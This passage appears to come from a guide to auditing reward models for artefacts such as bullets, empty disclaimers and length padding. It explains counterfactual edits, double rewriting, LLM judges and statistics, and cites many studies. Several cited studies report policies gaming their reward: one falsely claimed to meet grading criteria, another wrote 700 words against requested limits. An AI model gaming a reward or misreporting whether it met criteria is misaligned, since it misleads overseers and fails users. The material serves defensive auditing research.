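The blind verdicts can help distinguish the effect of bullets from that of better content. If the reader preferred the top completion in 15 of the 18 prompts where only it had bullets, better content may explain the scores. If the reader preferred it in only 5 and found it equal or worse in the rest, bullets are a more likely explanation. Settling the question requires scoring the same answer with and without its bullets.

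### A language model as a second reader

A language model can code thousands of completions, far more than two people could. It needs the prompt, the completions in random order and the coding sheet. Its instructions should leave out the scores, the names of the models that wrote the answers, and whatever the auditor already suspects.

They should also ask for a quotation to support each mark, and a program can check that the quoted words occur in the completion. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed during reinforcement learning that its answers met the grading criteria, even where the requested derivation was missing, and the judge model could still give those answers high scores. The team then had a judge regrade the suspicious answers and quote supporting text for each criterion.

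Judging each pair twice, with the order swapped the second time, shows which verdicts depend on position. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found almost no position bias when five models compared identical answers. But on a benchmark of tricky pairs with a clear right answer, counting a pair as a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 points. An auditor does better to read the pairs whose verdicts change than to count them as ties.

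A harder problem is that the language model may share the reward model's biases. Zhou and colleagues built a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, to measure such biases in both kinds of model. For features such as formatting, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared and had a language model add the feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. They then counted how many correct verdicts became wrong. For attractive formatting, the share was 22% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model that Wang and colleagues searched. The two models didn't necessarily fail on the same pairs, but a language model with this bias is a poor check on a reward model that also has it.

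These percentages include some noise, because verdicts also changed from wrong to right. Across all twelve biases in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times. Its accuracy fell by about 2 points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell by more than 21 points.

Soumik compared answers with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, the markup that produces bold text and lists. On 30 pairs, four of the five models chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time. Human readers chose it 57% of the time, but there were only two of them, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The models differed more on length. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models preferred answers padded with filler, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones.

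Instructions to a judge model help only a little. The judge prompt in *Cheems* includes an instruction not to let length affect the evaluation. This is easy to add, but Soumik found no strategy that reduced the preference for length in every model. Asking for step-by-step analysis reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for formatting from 0.76 to 0.60, measured as the share of pairs in which it chose Markdown minus the share in which it chose prose.

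A language model used to read the completions could also overlook flattery in a top completion and object to a warning the user needs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that language-model judges chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not.

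Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are more accurate, but adding more of them brings less independent evidence than it seems to. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 benchmark pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The team estimates the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth as

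n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. For these three judges the answer is 1.4. They did not test whether judges share errors with reward models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) did find correlated errors between language models and a different kind of judge, so a change of model type doesn't guarantee independence.

The choice of model also matters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), LLM judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer, and some judges also overrated models from their own provider. An auditor should therefore avoid using a reader from the policy's family or any model that labelled the reward model's training comparisons.

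Language models look more dependable on narrow questions. In *SpecEval*, which asked whether a response complied with a stated rule, they agreed with each human rater at least as well as the other humans did. This is a reason to use them to mark features and leave people to decide which answer is better. Before trusting the marks, the auditor can run the language model on 100 completions that two people have already coded and compare its kappa with theirs for each code separately, because a model that matches people on lists may still be unreliable on flattery.

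## Testing whether a feature itself raises the score

To test whether bullet points themselves raise the score, the auditor changes only the bullets in one answer and has the reward model score both versions.

Counting how often a feature appears in the top completions can mislead an auditor about its cause. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy to respond to prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. Under best-of-n selection, the chosen answer was more likely to mention "AI" as n increased, even when the scores came from outside reward models with no preference for the word. Those models preferred the good answers, which contained it. An auditor counting words in the top completions would have found a real problem, since training would spread the word, but would have blamed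 the reward model for a fault in the policy.

### Editing one feature at a time

Two versions of an answer that differ in one feature form a counterfactual pair. In the invented question about a pint of milk, the auditor can delete "Measurements may vary." from completion Q, which scored 4.6, leave the rest unchanged and rescore the completion. If the score drops to 4.2, the sentence added 0.4 points to that answer's score.

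The auditor should also try adding the feature to P, the plainer completion, because another feature in Q can hide the effect of removing it. Suppose the reward model scores tidy layouts higher, and either a list or bold text is enough to get the higher score. If Q has both, removing its list doesn't change its score, but adding a list to P, which has neither, raises P's score.

A script can make the simplest edits, such as removing bold markers or a stock closing phrase. Turning a list into prose usually takes a person or a language model. Wang and colleagues told their rewriting model to change as little as possible and to leave mistakes in place unless the edit required otherwise. If the rewriter corrects a wrong figure while removing the bullets, the difference in score reflects both changes.

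One pair proves little, because almost any rewording moves the score a bit. Wang and colleagues therefore average over many pairs. Write x for the prompt, y₁ for the version with feature A, y₀ for the version without it, and r for the reward model's score. Then

R(A) = the mean of r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀),

J(A) = the mean of J(x, y₁, y₀),

where J(x, y₁, y₀) is 1 if a judge prefers the version with the feature, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. They call A a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, so that the reward model favours the feature and the judge doesn't. The second condition is needed because a good reward model also has a positive R(A) for correctness. Their judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a small audit, people can judge the pairs, without knowing the scores or which version is the edited one.

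### Two cases worked through

Suppose an auditor tests two suspicions on 40 pairs each. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| | Bullets | Empty disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| R(A), the mean score difference | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| t | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Readers prefer the version with the feature | 24 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| J(A) | 0.60 | 0.175 |

The t value is the mean difference divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of pairs. For bullets, the standard error is 1.1/√40, or 0.174, so the t value is 0.62/0.174, or about 3.6. If bullets had no average effect, a t value at least this far from zero would occur in about one in 1,000 audits. The 95% confidence interval for R(A) is 0.27 to 0.97, so bullets almost certainly raise the score.

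But readers preferred the bulleted version in 24 of the 40 pairs, so the test shows no artefact. It doesn't show that bullets help either, because readers with no preference would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a true 60% preference from no preference would take around 200 pairs.

The disclaimer raises the score by less, and its t value of 2.6 would occur by chance a little more than once in 100 audits. Readers preferred the version without it in 33 of 40 pairs, a split that indifferent readers would produce less than once in 20,000 audits. Both conditions hold, so the disclaimer is an artefact.

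The Bradley–Terry formula shows roughly how far the reward model is off. The 0.62 gap for bullets corresponds to a predicted preference of 65%, close to the readers' 60%. The 0.45 gap for the disclaimer corresponds to 61%, but only 17.5% of the readers' choices favoured it.

The definition can miss features that the reward model overvalues. It doesn't count a feature as a bias if readers prefer it 55% of the time, even if the feature adds 3 points, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 95%. Training would push hard towards something readers only slightly prefer. The definition also excludes filler with a J(A) of exactly 0.5, although readers gain nothing from it. An auditor should therefore look at the size of R(A) alongside J(A), not just whether each passes its threshold.

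### A test on a planted fault

Hahm and colleagues also trained a reward model on comparisons between their policy's own answers. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the team paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.21% of the pairs only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. A reward model trained on these pairs could easily learn to reward the word as well as helpfulness and harmlessness.

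To check, the team had GPT-4.1-mini write two answers with similar content for each of 1,000 new prompts, one with the word "AI" and one without. The reward model scored the version with "AI" higher in 76.9% of pairs. The average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without, so R(A) was 0.61. In a separate check on pairs of this kind, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the word 79.4% of the time, so J(A) is at most 0.21.

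The team knew that the training data favoured the word "AI", so this is some evidence that paired tests can detect a real fault, at least a strong and simple one. But the model wrote both answers in each pair, and small differences in quality may have contributed to the average gap of 0.61. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to nearly 100%. The gap can't explain all of that increase, because the policy's better answers also tended to contain the word.

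### An automated search

An auditor can test only the features someone has thought of. Wang and colleagues automated the suggestions as well as the tests, and ran the following search on each of their topics:

1. A language model proposed features after reading scored answers. The team reversed the scores, so the model believed it was describing low-scoring answers. They hoped this would draw out features that people might dislike.
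2. The search started with about 64 candidates. A rewriting model added each one to sampled answers, and the team measured R(A) and J(A) on 16 prompts, then on 32 in later rounds.
3. The search dropped candidates with a low R(A) or a high J(A), and a language model wrote four variations on each survivor. After five rounds of testing, about ten candidates were left.
4. Rewriting models from three companies repeated the test on new prompts. The team kept candidates that passed both conditions with statistical significance, then removed duplicates and any that people wouldn't find undesirable.

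Seventeen candidates across all topics remained for a final test on prompts the search had never used. They included ending a coding answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a search about a made-up event, and putting three spaces between words. Ten of the 17 were significant for both the reward model (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B) and the judge.

The triple spaces surprised the team most. The candidates that led to them had failed. The reward model penalised both spelling errors, with an R(A) of −0.40, and repeated words, with an R(A) of −0.76. Extra spacing then scored 0.91, with a J(A) of 0.22, and triple spaces scored 0.41, with a J(A) of 0.03. These figures come from small batches, but they suggest that testing a few similar features before dropping a suspicion may also help in manual audits.

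Invented detail raised the score by 2.5 points, a larger gain than either of these. The team wrote the description of invented detail by hand before seeing the final test results, so they couldn't have fitted it to those results.

The search has covered only one family of reward models, and some of its pairs differ in more than the named feature. In one example, the original answer is the five-word refusal "I can't help with that." and the edited version adds a 13-word sentence suggesting a mental health professional. A higher score for the edited version may reflect the suggestion or just the added length.

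### What else an edit changes

Some features can't be changed without changing others, as when adding a 12-word disclaimer also makes an answer 12 words longer. As a control, the auditor can add a neutral sentence of the same length to the same answers. If the disclaimer raises the score by 0.45 and the neutral sentence raises it by 0.40, most of the disclaimer's effect comes from the extra words.

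The rewriter can also make changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, even when told to change only the target feature. Comparing the scores of the original and the rewrite then measures the combined effect of the feature and the corrections.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice and ignore the original's score. For an answer with bullets, the first rewrite turns them into prose, and the second turns that prose back into bullets. The auditor then compares the two rewrites. With Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that adds the feature and Re(y, 0) for one that removes it, the effect for an answer that starts with the feature is

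r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)),

and for an answer that starts without it,

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

Both versions have now been through the rewriter, so its usual tidying appears on both sides and cancels out.

To test this, Reber and colleagues needed a feature with no real effect. They chose whether a film review begins with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also removed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting that version to begin with a vowel again left the score at −5.6. With a single rewrite, we would compare the original with the first rewrite and conclude that the opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. With a double rewrite, we compare the two rewrites and get the correct effect, which is zero. As the team added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from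 zero, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The proof that double rewriting works depends on two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must be the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and their effect on the score must add to the feature's own effect. The first assumption fails if a rewriter drops facts when it turns lists into prose and doesn't restore them when it makes new lists. Even if both assumptions hold, double rewriting can't separate the effect of the disclaimer from the effect of its extra words, because those words appear whenever the disclaimer does.

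Reber and colleagues report separate effects for answers that already have the feature and answers that lack it, because the two can differ. For example, removing bullets from answers that have them may lower the score by 0.8 points, while adding them to answers written as prose may raise it by only 0.2. The 0.8-point drop helps explain why the existing top completions scored highest. The 0.2-point gain is closer to what the policy would gain by adding bullets to its other answers.

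Double rewriting is affordable, at about $60 in 2024 prices for both rounds on 25,000 film reviews. It can also change the conclusion. In tests on several leading reward models, length appeared to have a much larger effect when the team simply compared the average scores of long and short answers than when they used double rewriting. They suggest that what people call length bias may be mainly a product of such comparisons.

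Wang and colleagues define each pair as two rewrites of the same answer, one adding the feature and one removing it, which would remove some of this error. To save money, however, they used the original answer as the version without the feature, so any general polish from the rewriter could have raised R(A). That polish would probably have raised J(A) too, which makes a false finding less likely, because a feature counts as a bias only if J(A) is low. Using three rewriters guards against the quirks of any one model, but not against habits they all share, such as fixing typos.

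The shortcut also assumes that the originals lack the feature. One candidate feature, praising a conspiracy theorist's vigilance, was already in 33.1% of them. Those pairs could show little or no difference, so the measured effect was probably smaller than the true effect.

Auditors can check for such problems before scoring anything. A program can highlight every changed word, and a person who doesn't know the target feature can read both versions and say what changed. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check with a language model, which correctly identified the feature from most pairs.

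### Too many tests

Testing many features produces false alarms, as does checking many prompt types. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, as with the seven codes on the reading sheet. It is strict, so small audits may miss real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with 0.05 × k / L, where L is the number of tests. The auditor then finds the largest k whose p-value is within its limit and accepts that result and all those before it. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.018, with the other six above 0.2. The first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so four features pass. Only the first would pass Bonferroni. When the tests are independent, no more than 5% of the accepted findings should be false on average.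 That is enough for deciding what to investigate, but Bonferroni makes more sense before anyone changes the reward model.

For their final test, Wang and colleagues also required the effect to appear with at least two of the three rewriters. They doubled the second-smallest of the three p-values. With p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.30, the combined value is 0.0004. Multiplying by 17, the number of candidates, gives 0.0068, which is below their limit of 0.01 even though there was no significant effect with one rewriter.

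### Estimating many features without edits

Regression can estimate many features at once, and it works on answers the auditor has already coded. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label answers for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence, in a public dataset of 160,800 pairs. They then fitted

score = prompt effect + β₁ × feature₁ + β₂ × feature₂ + … + error,

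where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and each β estimates how many points the feature adds when the others stay the same. The prompt effect absorbs the differences between prompts. With two answers per prompt it cancels, and the regression compares the difference in scores with the differences in features.

The team ran the regression on versions of an open reward model from before and after it was trained on this dataset. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and the estimate for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The dataset was meant to teach harmlessness, so the rise in that estimate suggests that the method picks up real differences. Comparing the two versions also helps an auditor see which preferences came from the new data.

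The later version still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of pairs, but not all of these are clearly errors. In the pairs both versions got wrong, GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% in the pairs both got right. Some of the human choices may be noise, or the models may be making the same mistake.

Regression is weaker evidence of causation than editing. If answers with bullets also contain better examples, and nobody has labelled the examples, the estimated effect of bullets will include the effect of the examples. The labels can also be unreliable, since Revel and colleagues found that some changed with the labelling model. An auditor could use regression to rank the codes on the reading sheet, then edit answers to test the highest-ranked ones. Fifty pairs are too few to separate the effects of seven codes well, so the regression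 would probably require labelling several hundred answers with a language model.

### When an edit upsets the ranking

A feature may also make a reward model worse at telling good answers from bad. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a reward model gave to the better answer in a pair, before and after changing the prompts or the answers. They tried ten kinds of change, including typing errors in prompts, and synonyms, translation and Markdown formatting in answers.

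For each change, they divided the mean drop in probability across pairs by the standard deviation of the drops. Unlike t, this effect size doesn't grow just because there are more pairs. To get a p-value, they randomly flipped the signs of the drops many times and counted how often the resulting t value was at least as large as the real one. If this happens in 2 of 999 repetitions, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.003. This method works even when a few pairs have extreme differences, so it would also suit a small test of bullets or disclaimers.

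Zang and colleagues write that 21 of 26 reward models failed under changes to both prompts and answers, but the significance marks in their table for chat prompts show 15 failing under both and 22 under at least one. Synonyms and translation worsened performance most consistently. For the reward model that Wang and colleagues searched, the effect sizes were 0.45 for synonyms and 0.55 for translation. Markdown had an effect size of −0.49, meaning the model became more confident in the better answers.

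Markdown may still be an artefact despite that negative value. If formatting adds 2 points to both answers in a pair, the gap between them stays the same and this test doesn't detect the effect, but a policy could gain 2 points by formatting every answer.

The team also trained policies against ten of the reward models, once with clean prompts and answers and once with altered ones. The worse a reward model had done in the audit, the worse the policy trained on altered data did against the one trained on clean data, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This result is encouraging, but the team chose five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out medium-risk models tends to inflate a correlation.

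### How often a plausible explanation fails

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model's explanation of a score passes a test. The language model reads a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer and names a behaviour that might explain the gap. A rewriter adds that behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

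For one reward model, GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests 35.57% of the time. He and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to favour explanations that had passed the tests over ones that had failed, and its explanations passed 48.44% of the time. People may do better or worse, but these results are a good reason to test a reader's explanation before acting on it. Passing both tests once is weak evidence, because an edit that moved scores up or down at random would do so a quarter of the time.

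The method identified six suspected artefacts from 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B: padding, needlessly formal language, repeating the user's details, widening the topic, sounding more decisive and adding precise-looking uncertainty. He and colleagues illustrate each with a small edit to "You can expect around 70% accuracy." For the last, the edited answer includes "roughly 80–90% confidence", a figure the prompt does not support.

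The team then added the suspected artefacts to rejected answers and retrained the reward model to keep preferring the better answers. The model's average score on a benchmark of reward-hacking tricks rose from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary comparison data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the artefacts accounts for only about 2.5 points of the gain.

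## Length: telling a fuller answer from a padded one

An automated word count will often show that a top-scoring completion is longer than the one it is compared with, but not whether the extra words help anyone. Some long answers score well because they contain more information and others because they repeat themselves, so a person has to read the extra sentences to see what they add.

### What padding looks like

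Most padding restates the question, repeats a point, adds detail nobody asked for, or summarises the answer at the end. This invented answer to "Do the clocks change in Iceland in summer?" has all four kinds.

| Sentence | What it gives the user |
|---|---|
| Whether the clocks change in Iceland is a good thing to check before a trip. | Nothing. It restates the question. |
| No, Iceland stays on Greenwich Mean Time all year. | The whole answer. |
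| It does not switch to summer time in spring. | Nothing. It repeats the previous sentence. |
| Iceland is also known for its long summer days. | A fact, but not one the user wanted. |
| In summary, the clocks in Iceland do not change. | A summary of an answer too short to need one. |

Cutting the padding takes the answer from 51 words to nine: "No, Iceland stays on Greenwich Mean Time all year."

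These forms aren't always padding. A summary helps after several pages, and restating an ambiguous question shows which meaning the answer assumes. Unrequested detail can help too, like the warning about US pints in the earlier example. Coders can settle most cases with the padding question on the coding sheet.

### What researchers found in 2023

The best-known measurements are in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, then trained 7-billion-parameter policies against those reward models.

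| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
| Source of the preferences | Human annotators | Upvotes on Stack Exchange | A language model told to write better and worse replies |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, then 230 | 203, then 257 | 59, then 94 |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
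| Share of the score gain left within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The team sampled eight completions per prompt, calculated the correlation between length and score for each prompt, and averaged the correlations over prompts. A value of 1 would mean that score rose with length in a perfect straight line. Because each correlation uses only completions of the same prompt, differences between prompts don't affect the results.

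The training comparisons favoured length much less than the reward models did. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. To see how this mild imbalance could produce such strong correlations, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward models were learning little from most pairs. Where the gap was large, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when annotators had preferred the shorter one. The team suspects that a small set of easy pairs led the reward models to rely on length.

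Longer completions tended to score lower on a reward model that the team trained for harmlessness (a correlation of about −0.3), perhaps because a short refusal is usually harmless.

In one published example, the WebGPT policy answered the question of why adults don't roll out of bed with one 29-word sentence before training and seven sentences totalling 176 words afterwards. The longer answer lists the danger of falling out of bed among the reasons people don't fall out, suggests medication for people who move around at night, and concludes that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Most of its sentences make a new claim, so a reader looking only for repetition would miss much of the padding.

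### Comparing scores within length bins

When both length and score rise during training, comparing answers of similar length shows how much of the score gain remains when length is held roughly constant. Singhal and colleagues sorted answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide. They measured how much the average score in each bin changed from before training to after it, then averaged these changes, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

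Suppose there are only two bins and 100 answers from each stage, with these invented scores:

| | Short answers | Long answers | Average of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 answers, average 1.0 | 20 answers, average 3.0 | 1.40 |
| After training | 20 answers, average 1.2 | 80 answers, average 3.1 | 2.72 |
| Gain | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.32 |

Each bin holds 100 of the 200 answers, so the within-bin gain is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.15. That is 11% of the total gain of 1.32. The other 89% came from the policy writing more long answers.

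In the real experiments, the share left within bins was only 2% for WebGPT. That figure is unreliable because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few bins held answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Stack had the highest share, 53%, but its answers were already close to the length limit before training, so they had little room to grow.

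An auditor can do the same calculation before any training, with random completions as the "before" group and top completions as the "after" group. Scores differ between prompts, so the auditor should first subtract each prompt's average score from the scores of its completions. This won't separate padding from content, though. If the top completions are longer because each includes a useful example, the calculation still attributes the gain to length.

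### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. An answer of exactly the target length earns 1, and one half as long earns 0.5.

Simulated annotators built from OpenAI's models then compared each trained policy's answers with those of the starting policy. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone won 56% of the time and the one trained on the learned reward model won 58%. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. By this measure, training on the learned reward models gave almost no improvement over training on length alone.

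The other results don't fit the explanation that annotators simply picked the longer answer. The WebGPT policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, only 18 more than before training. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave a higher average, 141 tokens, but a win rate of 48%. Removing the KL penalty from length-only training also lowered the win rate, to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. The team hypothesizes that the penalty keeps the policy from filling space with repetition, so it reaches the target length by describing things more fully. If so, some of the extra length was useful.

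### Length in newer reward models

These experiments used small models from 2023, but developers can still get a strong length bias by training a newer model on older data. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on comparisons that Anthropic had published in 2022 and split the test pairs by which answer was longer. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B matched people's choice 80.7% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but 56.9% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. For one built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the second of which is worse than chance. Its overall accuracy of 66.4% hides this, because people had preferred the longer answer in 58% of pairs. Any developer with a held-out test set can make the same split in a few minutes.

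Zhao and colleagues also fitted a curve of score against length. The score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases dipped slightly. An auditor who adds padding only to long answers could therefore miss a bias that affects short ones.

Reward models whose developers have tried to remove the bias towards long answers can end up biased against them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and an older DeBERTa model from 2023. They used school maths problems, because a solution can grow much longer and stay correct. Each problem had a wrong solution (184 words on average), a correct one (171) and a verbose rewrite of the correct one (477). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

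They then tried a correction that finds the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates verbose answers from concise ones, and removes it before the model computes a score. Only the table's fifth column gives results after this correction.

| Reward model | Correct answer wins when concise | Correct answer wins when verbose | Pooled correlation of score with length, before correction | Pooled correlation, after correction | Within-prompt correlation, before correction |
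|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.611 | 0.067 | 0.168 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.369 | 0.441 | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.267 | 0.305 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.065 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.465 | 0.496 | 0.088 |

DeBERTa did better than chance only when the correct answer was the longer one. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, with AllenAI-Llama-8B scoring a wrong answer higher 44% of the time. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to developers' efforts to remove the preference for length. An 8-billion-parameter model did the rewriting, so some rewrites may contain mistakes that deserve a lower score.

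The pooled correlations are positive for all five models, which seems to contradict this result. But they come from a different, broader set of prompts, RewardBench 2, and they mix answers to different prompts, so they partly reflect which prompts get both long answers and high scores. The last column avoids this mixing by comparing 64 answers to each prompt in another set, AlpacaEval. Ignoring signs, the within-prompt correlations averaged 0.10 across the five models, while pooling the same answers gave 0.316. Best-of-n chooses among answers to one prompt, so the within-prompt figure is the one to use in an audit.

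These values are far below the 2023 values of 0.55 to 0.72, but reward models haven't necessarily improved by that much. DeBERTa dates from 2023 and has a within-prompt correlation of only 0.168 here, so some of the difference probably comes from the prompts and from the small model that wrote the answers. On maths problems, DeBERTa's correlation was 0.297, and those of the other four reward models were within 0.03 of zero.

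### A policy that ignored word limits

Length bias is easiest to recognise when the user has asked for a short answer. Liang, Li and colleagues, in *Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the example of a request for a 66-word appeal to sign a petition saving the television series *The Exorcist*. An open reward model, GRM-llama-3B, scored a 688-word reply 0.37 and a 58-word reply 0.22. Human raters gave the long reply 1 out of 5 and the short one 4. The team had used a sigmoid to put the reward model's scores between 0 and 1. Undoing that gives a gap of about 0.73, which means the model predicted that 68% of people would pick the long reply. The replies also differ in content, because the long one misread the request and explained why nobody can save a work of fiction.

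The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against this reward model. Its answers grew from an average of 195 words to 711. On prompts that asked for a set number of words, usually below 100, it wrote about 700 words every time. Some of its summaries were longer than the passages they summarised, and some answers broke off at the 1,024-token limit. This happened even though the training prompt asked for concise answers, according to *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), which describes the same rewards and base models.

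Using GPT-4 as a judge did not reveal the problem. Its average rating rose from 3.20 for the starting policy to 3.41 for the trained one, although its instructions listed conciseness among the criteria. Human ratings fell from 3.21 to 2.55. Liang and colleagues reported these results in an unfinished draft whose text and tables don't always agree, so the exact ratings deserve some caution, but the increase in length is too large for these inconsistencies to matter.

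### The case for longer answers

People often have good reasons to prefer a longer answer. Zhao and colleagues concede that readers tend to rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and that some users ask for detail. They do not settle whether the right correlation between length and preference is zero. Singhal and colleagues also accept that longer answers may be more informative. In one of their examples, the untrained policy told a user that a magnet would separate paper cups from plastic ones. The trained policy correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, then discussed the other options for several sentences. A reward model should score the trained policy's answer higher despite the padding.

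Some evidence, including the double-rewriting results of Reber and colleagues, also suggests that correlations overstate length bias. Fein and colleagues cite work that explains the preference for long answers by separating how desirable an answer is from how much information it holds. They also cite work that found attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect.

The objection is valid against any test that treats all preference for length as an error. But a reward model is still at fault if it gives extra points for saying three times that the clocks in Iceland don't change, or if it scores a wrong answer above a correct one because of their lengths. Fein and colleagues set out to measure the second fault. They accept that scores may be related to length in general, but ask that length make no difference when correctness is the same. That is a more reasonable standard for an audit, provided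 the two answers also contain the same useful content.

### Cut the padding, keep the content, rescore

To apply the paired test from the previous section to length, one reader lists every useful fact, step and warning in a top completion, then deletes the sentences that contribute nothing to the list. A second reader checks the shortened version against the list and restores anything missing. Neither reader changes a remaining sentence unless a deletion has broken it, for instance by leaving an "also" with nothing before it. The reward model then scores the original and shortened versions.

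A fall in score shows that the deleted words were earning something. To judge whether the fall is large, the auditor can make a second cut to the original, this time removing about the same number of words of useful content. Suppose the auditor does this for 40 answers, with these invented results:

| | Average fall in score | Readers who prefer the original |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 40 words of padding | 0.50 | 8 of 40 |
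| Cut 40 words of content | 0.60 | 35 of 40 |

Removing padding lowers the score nearly as much as removing content, although readers care a great deal about losing content and mostly welcome losing padding. This reward model therefore has a length artefact. If removing padding had lowered the score by only 0.05, the score would be following the content, and the top completions would be longer because they contained more of it.

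The auditor should also run the test in reverse, adding padding to the shorter comparison completions. The levelling-off that Zhao and colleagues found suggests that padding might raise the score of a 40-token answer a lot and that of a 400-token answer not at all. In that case, cutting the long answers would show no bias, but the policy could still gain reward by padding its short ones.

### Prompts that ask for brevity

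When a user asks for 50 words, it is hard to argue that a 300-word answer is better because it is fuller. The auditor can take two good answers to the same question, one of 300 words and one of 45, and score both under the original prompt and again with "Answer in under 50 words" added. A reward model that takes the limit into account should score the short answer higher under the second prompt. Because scores aren't comparable across prompts, the auditor compares the gap between the two answers under each. If the long answer leads by 0.8 without the limit and by 0.7 with it, the instruction has barely affected the scores. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.7 amounts to a prediction that 67% of people who asked for under 50 words would prefer the 300-word answer.

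Sampling shows whether training on the reward model's scores would teach the policy to ignore word limits. The auditor adds word limits to 40 prompts, samples 16 completions for each, and has a program count the words. Suppose that 30 of 40 randomly chosen completions, one per prompt, stay within the limit, but only 14 of the 40 highest-scoring ones do. Training on those scores would then teach the policy to ignore the limit. The program should also record how many words each completion runs over, because an excess of two or three is harmless. If the policy almost never keeps to a limit, the auditor will have to write some short answers by hand, because the samples will include too few for a comparison.

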